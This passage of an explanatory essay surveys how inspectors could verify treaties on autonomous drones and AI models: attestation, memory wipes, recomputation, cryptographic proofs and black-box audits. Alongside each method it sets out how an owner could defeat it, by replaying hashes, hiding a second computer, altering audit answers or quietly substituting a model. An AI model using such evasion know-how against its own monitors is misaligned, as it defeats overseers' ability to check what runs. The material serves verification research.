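The operating system is a weak point in the proposal. Mittelsteadt would leave it closed because states are unlikely to open it. On an ordinary computer, the operating system can change the memory of any program it runs, so a closed one could alter the checkpoint or get a command past it. One solution is to put the checkpoint and the release unit on a separate chip. Another is to keep the zones apart with a small open kernel such as seL4, whose isolation proofs cover much of what is needed.

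The scheme also fits some drones much better than others, because it needs a weapon that is separate from the steering. Many of the drones in Ukraine are flying bombs that attack by crashing into the target. An open zone around the fuse could ensure that a human armed the explosive, but the closed steering software would then determine what the drone hit. That software would therefore have to be open as well, and it is the part armed forces would most like to keep secret.

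Mittelsteadt acknowledges that the subsystems of existing machines are often so interconnected that engineers may be unable to separate them into zones, and that sending every command through one checkpoint could slow the machine down. Redesign would be expensive, so he expects states to introduce zones gradually as they develop new weapons. He compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the United States was still destroying its stockpile more than twenty years after the treaty took effect. The comparison shows that states sometimes accept slow and costly changes, but that pace is not very encouraging for drones, which armies replace within months.

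Mittelsteadt's other main worry is cybersecurity. Inspectors would learn how the part that fires the weapon works, and their government could look for flaws that would let it block the weapon or set it off. He thinks arms control may require accepting some loss of security. A formal proof could reduce that loss by ruling out at least some of these flaws before the inspectors arrive.

### Behaviour that is not in the code

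Even if inspectors read every line of the source code and confirm that the machine code matches it, some of what a drone does may depend on things outside that code.

In the simplest case, a setting determines whether the forbidden function runs. Some versions of the diesel software contained the test-recognition function but had no test profile switched on, so the code alone would not have shown which cars cheated. Inspectors therefore also need to see the settings and know who can change them. A rule that bans the function from the code altogether would be safer, because no setting could then turn it on.

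Remote updates replace the code that the inspector has read. The old code still shows how updates arrive and whose updates the drone will accept, and a treaty could require a design that accepts them only through a physical port. A proof also applies only to the version that engineers verified. *It's Time* notes that the maintainers of seL4 have committed to redoing their proofs whenever they change the main version of the kernel. Few other developers do anything similar. Inspectors need hashes and attestation (evidence from the hardware about what software it has loaded) to find out whether a drone still runs the version they examined.

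Reading the code is least useful for neural networks. The code that runs a network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and it looks much the same whatever the network does. It can show an inspector where the network's output goes, such as whether the label "person" ever reaches a drone's weapon. But what the network recognises depends on its weights, so to find out whether the drone is searching for damaged power lines or for soldiers, an inspector would have to run the network and see how it responds.

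## How can an inspector know that the running software is the software that was examined?

An inspector who has examined a drone's software can keep its hash and compare it with one taken later. Mittelsteadt suggests fitting the drone with a "hashing device" that would hash the software from time to time and broadcast the result, so that nobody has to visit. The device is hypothetical, and whether its reports could be trusted depends largely on who builds it. If the drone's own computer calculates the hash, the owner can program it to send the old hash no matter what software it is running.

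A drone with spare memory can pass a hash check while running other software, even if the inspector sends a new random number each time and asks for a hash of the number and the software together. The random number keeps the owner from preparing the answer in advance, but the drone can calculate it from a stored copy of the approved software that it never runs.

Inspectors can keep a machine's software from interfering with their check by reading the memory with their own equipment, as casino regulators do. A testing laboratory examines the program of a new slot machine and records its hash, which the industry calls a signature. Inspectors later check that machines on the casino floor give the same signature. Many older machines keep the program on a removable chip, which an inspector can take out and read in a separate device.

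Armed forces are very unlikely to let foreign inspectors copy a weapon's memory in this way, because the copy would contain everything the hash was meant to keep secret. The inspector therefore usually depends on an answer the drone calculates, and needs some reason to believe it.

### Remote attestation

In remote attestation, a chip that the owner cannot reprogram signs a statement of what software the machine has loaded. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general design for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. A typical version has four steps:

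1. When the machine starts, a small program in read-only memory runs first. It hashes the next program and stores the hash in a security chip before starting that program. The next program does the same for the core of the operating system, which can do the same for each application.
2. The inspector sends a random number that nobody could have predicted.
3. The security chip signs the stored hashes together with the random number, using a private key that never leaves the chip.
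4. The inspector checks the signature and the number, and compares the hashes with those of the software that inspectors examined.

The random number stops the owner from replaying an old statement. A modified program can't hide the change, because the chip already holds its hash by the time it runs. Software also can't overwrite a stored hash in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the security chip that most PCs use. The TPM hashes each new value together with the stored one, so the final value depends on everything the machine has recorded since it last restarted.

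Nothing checks the read-only program or the chip. The inspector has to trust whoever made them and whoever put the key into the chip at the factory, since anyone with a copy of the key can sign false statements. Birkholz and colleagues note that the owner of a device must often be unable to extract or change its keys, as with mobile phones. This works for phones because the manufacturer and the user are different parties, but a state that builds its own drones is both manufacturer and user. The inspecting state would therefore want to supply the chip, but the inspected state would worry about what else a foreign chip might do inside its weapon.

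A valid signature also shows only that some genuine chip has loaded the approved software. A drone could carry two computers, one that sends evidence to inspectors and another that flies it. The design by Birkholz and colleagues allows for machines with several computers, with a main one collecting evidence from the rest. But an undeclared computer sends no evidence, so somebody still has to open the drone and trace the wires that lead to the weapon. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the same weakness in data centres, where an owner could mix chips that report their work with chips that do not. It suggests that each compliant chip should request a certificate, signed by the inspecting side, from its neighbours.

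The cost of the hardware is a smaller obstacle. *PURE* (De Oliveira Nunes, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2019) describes a way for very simple devices to prove that they have updated, erased or restarted themselves, using only 0.4% more hardware. Its security proof covers malware that controls all of the device's software, but a state inspecting another state's drones also has to worry about changes to the hardware.

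### Checking a device by its speed

Many cheap devices have no security chip, so researchers have tried to detect altered code on them by timing their answers. Perito and Tsudik's *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* describes one such method, SWATT. The device must read its memory in a random order that the inspector has just chosen and calculate a checksum, a short value similar to a hash. If the owner has replaced part of the approved code and kept the original elsewhere, the device has to check before each read whether the address is an altered one and, if so, fetch the original. This takes extra time, so the right answer arrives late.

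The delay is small, and *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) points out that networks add unpredictable delays. Researchers have also defeated several methods that rely on timing. In one attack, they compressed the approved code to make room for other code, then unpacked the approved code when the check needed it. An owner could also install a faster processor or have a faster computer nearby calculate the answer. Perito and Tsudik observe that attestation by software alone is impossible in general against someone who can change the hardware. Timing may still be useful to a company that suspects malware in its own sensors, but I would not expect it to convince a state that is inspecting a rival's weapons.

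### Wiping the device first

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik proposed a method in which the inspector makes the device overwrite everything it stores and then installs the approved software, without searching for forbidden code. To confirm the overwriting, the inspector demands a proof of secure erasure. In the simplest version, the inspector sends as much random data as the device has memory and asks for all of it back.

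Suppose a device with 64 kB of memory has to return 64 kB of random data. If it keeps 1 kB of old code, it has room for only 63 kB of the data. Random data has no patterns, so the device can't compress it and has to guess the missing 1,024 bytes, or 8,192 bits. The chance of guessing them all is 1 in 2 to the power of 8,192, a number with 2,467 digits. Keeping even 16 bytes of old code would mean guessing 128 bits, which is still hopeless. A faster computer would not help, because the missing bits can't be calculated from the data the device kept.

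Returning all the data is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also give a version with a short reply. The device returns a message authentication code, a kind of hash that needs a key, calculated over everything in its memory. The key is the last part of the random data, so the device has to store everything that came before it until the calculation can start. With an ordinary hash, the device could process the data as it arrived and then discard it. On a small wireless sensor with 644 kB of memory, sending the data took about 59 seconds and calculating the authentication code took another 28.

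The method rests on several assumptions:

- The device has no hidden memory. An extra memory chip could hold the forbidden program during the wipe.
- The device gets no outside help. Otherwise another computer could store the random data for it.
- A small program in read-only memory carries out the procedure, and nobody has changed the hardware.

These assumptions are reasonable for a sensor that may have picked up malware. But a state could violate any of them in its own drone, so inspectors would have to open the drone and look for extra memory. Inspectors could prevent the drone from getting outside help by jamming its radio or putting it in a metal enclosure that blocks signals.

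*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) replaces this isolation with a time limit. Once the device has filled its memory, the inspector asks for randomly chosen blocks, and each must arrive within a very short time. A radio signal travels about 300 metres in a microsecond, so a helper more than 150 metres away could not answer within a microsecond, however good its computer was. Bursuc and colleagues prove that their three protocols are secure against a distant helper with unlimited memory, but a helper inside the drone's casing would still defeat them.

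The method also works on larger machines. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes experiments for the company Amodo in which the machine uses a short seed to generate the data that fills its memory, which avoids hours of transmission. A machine could cheat by discarding some of the data and recalculating it on request, but the design makes this too slow. Recalculating a missing value takes at least 65,536 hashes, and the processor can calculate only about 40,900 in the millisecond allowed for a reply.

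On a Raspberry Pi 5, a newer version of the small computer used on some Ukrainian drones, the program wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of main memory and all of an attached disk. The remaining 100 MB or so is still easily enough to hide a program. For one compute tray of a GB200, a recent Nvidia AI server, samdorey estimates that a wipe would take 43 minutes without the disks and possibly more than 24 hours with them. The owner has to wipe all parts of the system at once, because data could otherwise move from one disk to another ahead of the wipe.

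### Between one check and the next

Neither attestation nor erasure closes the time-of-check to time-of-use gap, since the owner can install something else afterwards. The gap can be long even when the inspector has just received an attestation, because a device may sign values it recorded much earlier, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. A drone computer that started on Monday can accurately attest on Thursday to what it loaded on Monday, even though someone may have altered the program in its memory since then.

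Evidence that covers the whole interval between two checks would show what the machine loaded in that time. A TPM counts how often the machine has restarted and includes the count in what it signs. If the count is the same at two checks a month apart, and the stored value matches a list of approved programs, the machine has loaded nothing else in between, provided that it records everything it loads. A drone restarts for nearly every flight, so it would have to save a signed statement each time, and a missing statement would show up as a jump in the count. This evidence would not reveal a change to a program that is already running. Perito and Tsudik describe a system that monitors running software for such changes, but it checks only some of the software's properties, and an attacker can make changes that don't affect them.

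The two sides could also restrict updates. Some common microcontrollers let the designer lock part of the memory, and one that Perito and Tsudik used has electronic fuses that nobody can reset without opening the chip's package. If the code that releases a weapon sits in locked memory, the owner cannot change it with a remote upload, but also can't fix bugs in it, which is a serious drawback for a weapon in use. A milder rule would let the drone install only updates that both states have signed, but few armed forces would give a rival a veto over their software.

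Unannounced checks don't prevent the owner from running a forbidden version between checks, but they make doing so risky. Suppose the owner runs the forbidden version 10% of the time. A check at a random moment misses it with probability 0.9, so 30 independent checks have a 1 - 0.9^30, or about 96%, chance of catching it at least once. If the forbidden version runs only 1% of the time, the same 30 checks have a 26% chance of catching it, and the inspector needs about 300 checks to reach 95%.

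The calculation assumes that the owner cannot react to a check. If the inspector gives an hour's notice and changing the software takes ten minutes, the owner can restore the approved version before every check, and the probability of detection falls to zero however many checks the inspector makes. Notice periods that work for missile silos are therefore far too long for software. A practical check would be an attestation challenge sent by radio that the drone must answer within seconds. The rules would also have to cover drones that are out of contact, because the owner could otherwise avoid challenges by keeping a drone out of contact whenever it runs the forbidden version.

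Random checks cannot catch an owner who saves the forbidden version for a war. Until then that version never runs, so the formula gives a detection probability of zero. Random checks work much better for systems whose owners gain from the forbidden version only by using it regularly, such as a commercial AI service.

### Seals and emissions

Anti-tamper methods make a system harder to alter or make alterations visible. According to Mittelsteadt, the US Department of Defense aims to make tampering so slow and expensive that a newer version will have replaced the technology by the time an attacker succeeds. Many of these methods protect an owner against outsiders, so they have limited use against the owner. Obfuscation, for example, scrambles a program so that it still runs but people cannot read it. The owner has the original and can write a new version. Mittelsteadt suggests that inspectors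 could keep the scrambled program as a record for later comparison, but the best techniques at the time could be cracked in about a day, and a hash does the same job while revealing less.

Physical protection is more promising. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests storing a chip's keys and records in memory inside a secure enclosure and filtering the power supply, because attackers can cause errors by disturbing a chip's power. Aarne (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, proposes combining attestation with tamper-evident cameras and a log of who entered the building. A seal that the owner can break can still be useful to an inspector if breaking it always leaves a trace.

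Inspectors could also monitor a machine from outside. Computers give off weak electromagnetic radiation that varies with what they are processing. Mittelsteadt proposes attaching a sensor to an inspected drone, recording the patterns that the approved software produces, and alerting inspectors if a new pattern appears. The sensor would not read any code, so the owner would reveal less. In research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a nearly identical system detected malware more than 99% of the time.

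The rate would probably be lower for a drone. An owner who obtained a copy of the sensor could adjust the new software until the sensor no longer detected it, which ordinary malware authors have no chance to do. Ageing circuits, power lines and radar jamming also change the emissions, so a drone near a front line might set off many false alarms. New weights may be especially hard to detect, because the chip does the same multiplications with different numbers. An alarm would be a good reason for another inspection, which is roughly Mittelsteadt's view, but weak evidence of a violation.

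### AI models on protected chips

For an AI model in a data centre, the inspector mainly wants to know whether the weights in use are the ones that someone tested. A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that keeps computation private, can attest to the weights as well as the code without revealing either. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that proving which version of a model is running is technically tractable and commercially useful. It notes that Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers so that others can attribute them to a particular set of weights.

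According to the same report, current trusted execution environments are typically impractical for the most powerful models because those models' weights take up several terabytes. They can also be slow. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small image model entirely inside one, and a job that normally took 6.8 seconds took 211 seconds.

These environments also typically offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, which can extract their secrets or bypass their safeguards. A cloud customer who mainly fears remote hackers may accept this, but an inspector faces an owner who can take a chip to a laboratory and work on it for months. An owner who extracts the signing key from a single chip can attest to the approved model while running another one. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that attestations from inside a state's own data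 centre are probably insufficient by themselves when the state is the adversary, and recommends adding measurements from outside, such as power consumption.

### Running the computation again

Inspectors can rely less on the owner's chips if they can repeat some of the work. In recomputation, the company running the model logs every query and answer and gives the inspector a hash of each record. The inspector later picks some records at random, and a computer that both sides trust runs those queries again with the declared weights. If the results match, the declared model could have produced the answers, and a different model almost certainly would not have. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the trusted computer could report only whether the declaration was correct. The paper describes the need for access to the code as a major downside.

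Even when everyone is honest, the results often differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down to 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 plus 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU, the kind of chip that runs most large AI models, adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size (the number of queries processed together).

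For this reason, inspectors have had to accept answers that match only approximately. The company could exploit this tolerance by hiding messages in the small differences or by processing undeclared queries alongside the declared ones.

Most of this variation is predictable. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran models repeatedly with the same type of chip, weights, software, batch size and division of work between chips. The results were identical to the last bit, even on different physical chips of the same type. The only true randomness came from a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, and modern software rarely uses these. The company therefore needs to record little beyond its fixed set-up and the batch size at each step. Earlier methods that made results independent of batch size reduced a system's speed by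 about 20%, although the Chinese company DeepSeek has since reported very little slowdown.

Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. In tests on one of the main components of a small language model, it matched all 71 million intermediate values exactly. An inspector can therefore check the work of a GPU without owning one. The program is much slower than a GPU, but the inspector needs to check only a random sample of the records. If 1% of them are false, checking about 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, whatever the size of the data centre.

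Exact matching can also reveal undeclared queries. If the company adds one to a batch, the batch size changes, and this usually changes the rounding of the declared answers. However, when the model was reading in texts of more than about 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), batch size no longer affected the rounding, so exact matching would not reveal an extra query there. The experiments covered only the use of finished models. Training relies more on the routines that add numbers in an unpredictable order, although developers can replace them.

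*Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes the rounding problem by calculating with whole numbers, whose sum is the same in any order, so different types of hardware produce identical results. A company would have to change how it runs its models to use this method, whereas Cankaya's works with standard software.

A perfect match still does not show that the company has logged everything. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre and hashing all the traffic. The inspector could then pick any piece of traffic and require the company to account for it. The taps split the light in the optical fibres, so neither side has to trust a processor the other has built. This covers the whole interval between inspections,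 but only for information that leaves through the cables. The memory wipes that samdorey tested are meant to deal with what remains inside.

### Auditing further training

A company can add a forbidden capability to an approved model by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data). Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE to check fine-tuning. They designed it for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model whose weights they are not allowed to see, which is close to an inspector's position.

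AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the network for a few training steps. The company stores the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and it must send the customer their hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will pick. After the training, the customer picks some blocks at random, and a trusted execution environment recalculates them from the stored numbers and compares the results. Each block is small enough to fit in the environment, which never has to hold the whole model.

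The recording added 11% to 28% to the training time of a model with 14 billion weights, and 18% to 36% for one with 8 billion. The chance of detection depends on how much of the training the company tampered with. If the company skipped half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks would reveal it 99.3% of the time. If it altered a tenth of the weights at a single step, checking half of the blocks would reveal it only 50% to 75% of the time. An inspector looking for a small, deliberate change may have to check every block.

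AFTUNE accepts small rounding differences, which is a problem with bfloat16, a compact number format common in AI. When Jin and colleagues checked a model's answers in this format, ordinary rounding errors were in many cases as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter the answer, so they recommend a more precise format for checking answers. Like all trusted execution environments, the system is also vulnerable when the owner has physical access. It checks only the training that the company declares, so a secret fine-tuning run would be detected only if the company used the resulting model for answers that someone audits.

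### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. A company could publish a cryptographic commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, and attach a proof to each answer showing that those weights produced it. This is the most attractive method in principle because the inspector would not need to see the weights or trust the company's hardware.

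This method is slow. Jin and colleagues cite a system that needs up to 15 minutes to prove a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, an answer of 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, would take about three days. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the work by having the company commit to a record of the whole computation and then reveal only randomly chosen parts. In tests that included a language model with 7 billion weights, this greatly shortened proving times that had run to minutes, but the random sample may miss a small amount of cheating. Full proofs are getting faster too, and *AViD Workshop 2026* calls real-time proofs for the most advanced models increasingly plausible in the coming years.

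Even if proofs took no computation or time to produce, they would cover only the answers they accompany. They would also require the company's cooperation, as do attestation, recomputation and AFTUNE. If the company refuses, an inspector with black-box access has to identify the model from its answers alone.

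## What can an inspector learn by querying a system from outside?

Black-box access is useful mainly because sending queries and reading the answers takes little cooperation from the company. If the public can use the system, the inspector can pose as an ordinary customer. A few hundred queries can show how often a bank's software approves loans, or that a website is serving a cheaper AI model than the one it advertises. But the company produces every answer, so it can treat the inspector's queries differently if it recognises them.

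Most of the mathematics on this problem comes from audits for discrimination. Suppose a model approves or refuses loans, and a rule limits the difference between the approval rates of men and women. Researchers call this difference the demographic parity gap. If the model approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.1. The inspector estimates the gap by submitting applications from both groups and comparing the approval rates.

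### Changing the model after the audit

In 2022 Yan and Zhang described an audit as a game in which the company answers honestly at first and may switch to another model later. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues studied how well an inspector can do in this game in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024). The company first declares what class of model it uses, such as decision trees. The inspector then sends queries and may choose each one based on earlier answers. Afterwards the company may switch to any other model in the declared class that gives the same answers to those queries. If the answers differed, the inspector could expose the switch by repeating the queries.

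The inspector therefore has to consider every model in the class that agrees with the answers so far, because the company could switch to any of them. The audit is manipulation-proof if all these models have similar gaps. If the class is simple, a clever inspector might reach that point quickly by asking about applications on which the remaining models disagree.

Godinot and colleagues proved in 2024 that cleverness doesn't help if the class can fit any data. Suppose it contains every possible way of answering. The largest possible difference between the gaps of two models that agree on the audited queries is then

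2 - (a + b)

where a is the share of all possible applications from men that the inspector has submitted, and b is the same share for women. A gap can lie anywhere between -1 and 1, so a difference of 2 means that the audit has ruled out nothing. Take 10,000 possible applications, half from each group. After 400 queries, 200 per group, a and b are both 0.04, and the difference can still be 1.92. To bring it below 0.1, the inspector would have to submit more than 95% of all possible applications.

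The formula depends on how many applications from each group the inspector has submitted, but not on which ones. If every combination of answers is possible, the inspector learns nothing about one application from the answer to another. After the audit, the company could approve all the remaining men and refuse all the remaining women, or do the reverse, and either model would match every answer the inspector saw. Picking applications at random, in the right numbers from each group, therefore gives as strong a guarantee as any other choice.

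No real model can fit everything, so Godinot and colleagues extended the result to models that can memorise arbitrary answers to a limited number of queries and still behave as their owner wants on the rest, as many large models can. For these models, they found a lower limit on the uncertainty that depends only on how many queries come from each group. They conclude that no strategy can audit the large models now in use more efficiently than random sampling. In experiments where the audit covered 10% of the data, the uncertainty came close to its maximum of 2 for the most flexible models on two of the three datasets, but stayed low for simple linear models on the larger datasets.

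A random sample of 400 queries still estimates the current gap to within about 0.1, but the company can change its model afterwards. The inspector can then send fresh random queries, because the company can't have fitted its new model to queries it has never seen. That only works if the company can't tell which queries come from the inspector.

### Changing the answers during the audit

A company that recognises the audit can alter some of its answers instead of using a second model. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits* (Godinot et al., August 2026) calculates how few it has to alter. If the audit contains 200 men and 200 women, changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005. A company whose gap between the two rates is 0.01 above the limit can therefore pass by changing two of the 400 answers. Unequal groups make this easier, because with only 40 women in the audit,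 changing the answer for one woman would move the gap by 0.025.

An inspector can try to catch this with canary queries, whose true answers the inspector already knows. For example, the inspector might have sent the same query to the public version of the service as an ordinary customer. If the company alters its answer to a canary, the inspector notices. The chance of catching the company at least once is

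1 - (1 - qm/n)^k

where n is the number of queries in the audit, m the number of answers the company changes and k the number of canaries. The factor q is the probability that the company cannot tell a canary from the other queries. With two changed answers out of 400, five canaries and q = 0.8, the chance is about 2%. Even 50 canaries would raise it only to about 18%. Adding many more would defeat the purpose, since an inspector who could get 400 true answers elsewhere wouldn't need the audit.

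### Hiding the audit in a larger set

Meta could clean up its Ad Library for Japanese regulators because it knew which searches to expect. The protocol that Godinot and colleagues propose keeps the company from knowing which of its answers the inspector will read. It has three steps:

1. The inspector and the company agree on a large set of candidate queries, say 2,000.
2. The company answers all of them and sends the inspector a cryptographic digest, which works like a hash and stops the company from changing the answers later.
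3. The inspector picks 400 of the candidates at random and fetches only those answers, using private information retrieval. This is a way to read an entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which entry it was.

In rough outline, the inspector retrieves an entry by sending an encrypted list with a 1 in that entry's position and a 0 everywhere else. The company cannot decrypt the list but can still multiply its database by it, and the result contains only the wanted entry, encrypted so that only the inspector can read it. The method is fast enough, since one retrieval from a 1 GiB database, which is vastly larger than 2,000 yes-or-no answers, took about 0.12 seconds. The company also reveals no more than in an ordinary audit, because the inspector still sees only 400 answers.

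The company now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 candidates. It also has to go further than the rule requires, because a random sample of 400 may happen to show a larger gap than the full set. For a company that wants to pass with probability 1 - d, the theorem gives a safety margin of

√(2 ln(4/d) / s)

where s is the size of the smaller group in the sample. With 200 people in each group and a 95% target, the margin is about 0.21. The company must therefore lower the gap by 0.22 in total, and with 1,000 candidates in each group this takes about 220 changed answers. Five canaries would then catch it about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the ordinary audit.

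Making 220 changes is enough for the company to pass with 95% probability, but nobody has proved that it needs so many. The margin is generous because it comes from an inequality that holds for any data. A rough calculation with the normal distribution gives a margin of about 0.07. The company would then need only about 84 changes, and the chance of catching it would fall to around 16%. If it were willing to fail half the time, it would need no margin, and ten changes among 2,000 answers would be enough. That is the same proportion as two among 400, so the canaries would be no more likely to catch it than before. The protocol's benefit therefore comes from the company's wish to be sure of passing, and hardly from the size of the candidate set.

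The calculation also assumes the rule tolerates a gap of at least 0.21, because the company can't push its gap below zero to gain more margin. Under a stricter limit, the theorem no longer guarantees the company a 95% chance. But a strict limit combined with a small sample would also fail some honest companies by bad luck.

Godinot and colleagues estimated the effect on three real datasets, which cover credit-card customers, reoffending among criminal defendants (COMPAS), and Twitter posts (HateDay). For each, they assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its gap and that the inspector had up to 50 canaries. The table gives the results for 50 canaries.

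| Dataset and groups | True gap | Changed answers, ordinary audit | Changed answers, hidden audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 0.027 | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, education | 0.044 | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
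| Credit cards, marriage | 0.009 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit nearly doubled the chance of detection in most of the seven rows. In all of them, the limit was smaller than the safety margin, so the company had to remove its whole gap instead of half of it. This helps when the gap is large, but the method did very little for HateDay. The gap there was tiny and the smaller language group made up only 8% of the posts, so the company could pass by changing 26 of 36,450 answers. Few inspectors would have 50 canaries, and with five, the highest chance of detection in the table drops from 90% to 21%.

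The company still knows all the candidate queries, so it can make its model behave well on all of them and badly elsewhere. This is manageable for a lending model if the candidates resemble real applicants. It would be worse for a ban on helping to build weapons, because a list of candidate questions about weapons would show the company what its model should refuse. The inspector could avoid sharing a list if the company ran its model on encrypted queries, but that is far slower and often requires changes to the model.

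### Checking for a substituted model

Inspectors may also want to know whether the model that answers the public is the one somebody tested. With Llama 4, users could settle this by downloading the weights. If the weights are secret and the company refuses attestation or recomputation, inspectors can judge only by the model's answers.

Most of the research concerns relays, companies that resell access to other companies' AI models. A relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one, and its customers see only the text it returns. To detect this, an auditor sends the same queries to the relay and to a reference, a copy of the declared model that the auditor trusts. Language models choose their words partly at random, so two answers from the same model to the same query usually differ. The auditor therefore has to compare many answers to judge whether both sets could plausibly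 have come from one model.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested the methods available at the time for detecting whether a provider had substituted one model for another. Most did badly when the provider tried to hide the substitution. Asking the model its name fails because the provider can instruct it to give another one. Programs trained to recognise a model's style can tell different models apart about 98% of the time, but they did no better than chance at telling a model from its quantized version, a copy with less precise weights that is cheaper to run. Scores on standard benchmarks can also be too close to distinguish the two. On a well-known test of general knowledge, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and a quantized version scored 77.8%.

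Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that measures how often answers have the same word (strictly, token) in the same position. If the service's answers match each other more than they match the reference's answers, the two sets probably come from different models. The test had some success when the provider served a quantized version of a large model to everyone. But when only 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

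Substituting only some of the answers is an obvious strategy for a dishonest provider, since it still saves money and leaves most answers genuine. The auditor can't just look for smaller differences, because honest providers' answers differ too. Providers choose how much randomness to allow (the temperature), and many add a system prompt, which is standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Their hardware and software also round numbers differently. Cai and colleagues set two models to pick the most likely word every time, which should remove the randomness, and sent 100 queries to several commercial services. The services' outputs never exactly matched those of the same models on the researchers' own machines.

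### Questions that give a model away

Four methods from 2026 do much better. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses questions about numerical facts at the edge of what the declared model can recall. Most models answer correctly on common facts, and on very obscure ones a model's guess changes from one attempt to the next. In between are facts on which one model keeps giving the same answer, right or wrong, while others often give a different one.

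To build a test, they have the reference model propose such facts and keep only those on which its answers stay consistent under different settings. They measure how often the reference model still contradicts its stored answers, and flag a service that contradicts them significantly more often. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, contradicted its stored answers on 4.3% of 681 questions, while one relay that claimed to sell this model contradicted them 47.9% of the time.

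Fang and colleagues tested the method on 16 commercial models, covering every substitution of one model for another that was cheaper or in the same price range. It caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. When they varied the system prompt and temperature, it caught all 60 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without one. Under the same conditions, the word-matching test wrongly flagged 29 of those 30. Each check cost at most $0.67, excluding the cost of producing the questions. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 services on six real relay platforms and flagged seven. Six of those seven claimed to offer Claude models. A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the reference, but it doesn't identify the cause.

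In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask for random numbers instead. Language models are bad at producing random numbers, and each is biased in its own way. The paper's method, IRIS, learns these biases from samples and looks for answers that would be unusual for the declared model. The researchers tested it on 272 pairs, each with a declared model and a substitute that answered 30% of the queries. For 218 of the pairs, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average using 80 queries, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases without substitution. The other 54 pairs were too hard, often because the two models were closely related.

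The number of queries depends mainly on how often the substitute answers and how often it gives itself away. Suppose it handles a share e of the queries, and a share r of its answers would practically never come from the declared model. Each query then has a probability er of revealing it. To keep the chance of missing it below d, the auditor needs about

ln(1/d) / (er)

queries. If the substitute handles 10% of the traffic and half of its answers are revealing, 60 queries give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Halving the substitute's share doubles the number of queries. Between close relatives there may be no revealing answers at all, only slightly different frequencies. In that case, halving the share makes the test four times as expensive.

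### Allowing for honest variation

*API-TAIL* (Mei et al., 2026) deals with honest variation more directly. The auditor has the declared model's weights and can calculate how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. An honest change of temperature or system prompt tends to make the whole batch somewhat more or less surprising, but if another model wrote some of the answers, a few are much more surprising than the rest. The method adjusts one temperature setting to fit the whole batch, then counts the answers that are still more surprising than expected by over three standard deviations.

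To decide how many such answers are too many, Mei and colleagues ran the declared model in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and used the worst result to set the limit. The limit came to between five and eight answers out of 200. For each of 26 honest services, at most 6.9% of audits raised a false alarm. In 13 of 16 settings, the method caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. Two older tests, adjusted to tolerate the same honest variation, caught none at this level.

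It did worst when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, which it detected only 33% of the time in one setting. It almost never detected the old release when that release came from the developer's own platform and the answers were long, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers coming from the old model. This weakness matters to an inspector because a company might well swap an approved version for one that differs only a little.

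The results also depend heavily on the list of legitimate configurations. When Mei and colleagues left settings that discourage a model from repeating itself off the list, the method flagged the developer's own service in 27% of audits on short answers. An inspector would have to agree on the list with the company beforehand, and the company would have an interest in making it long.

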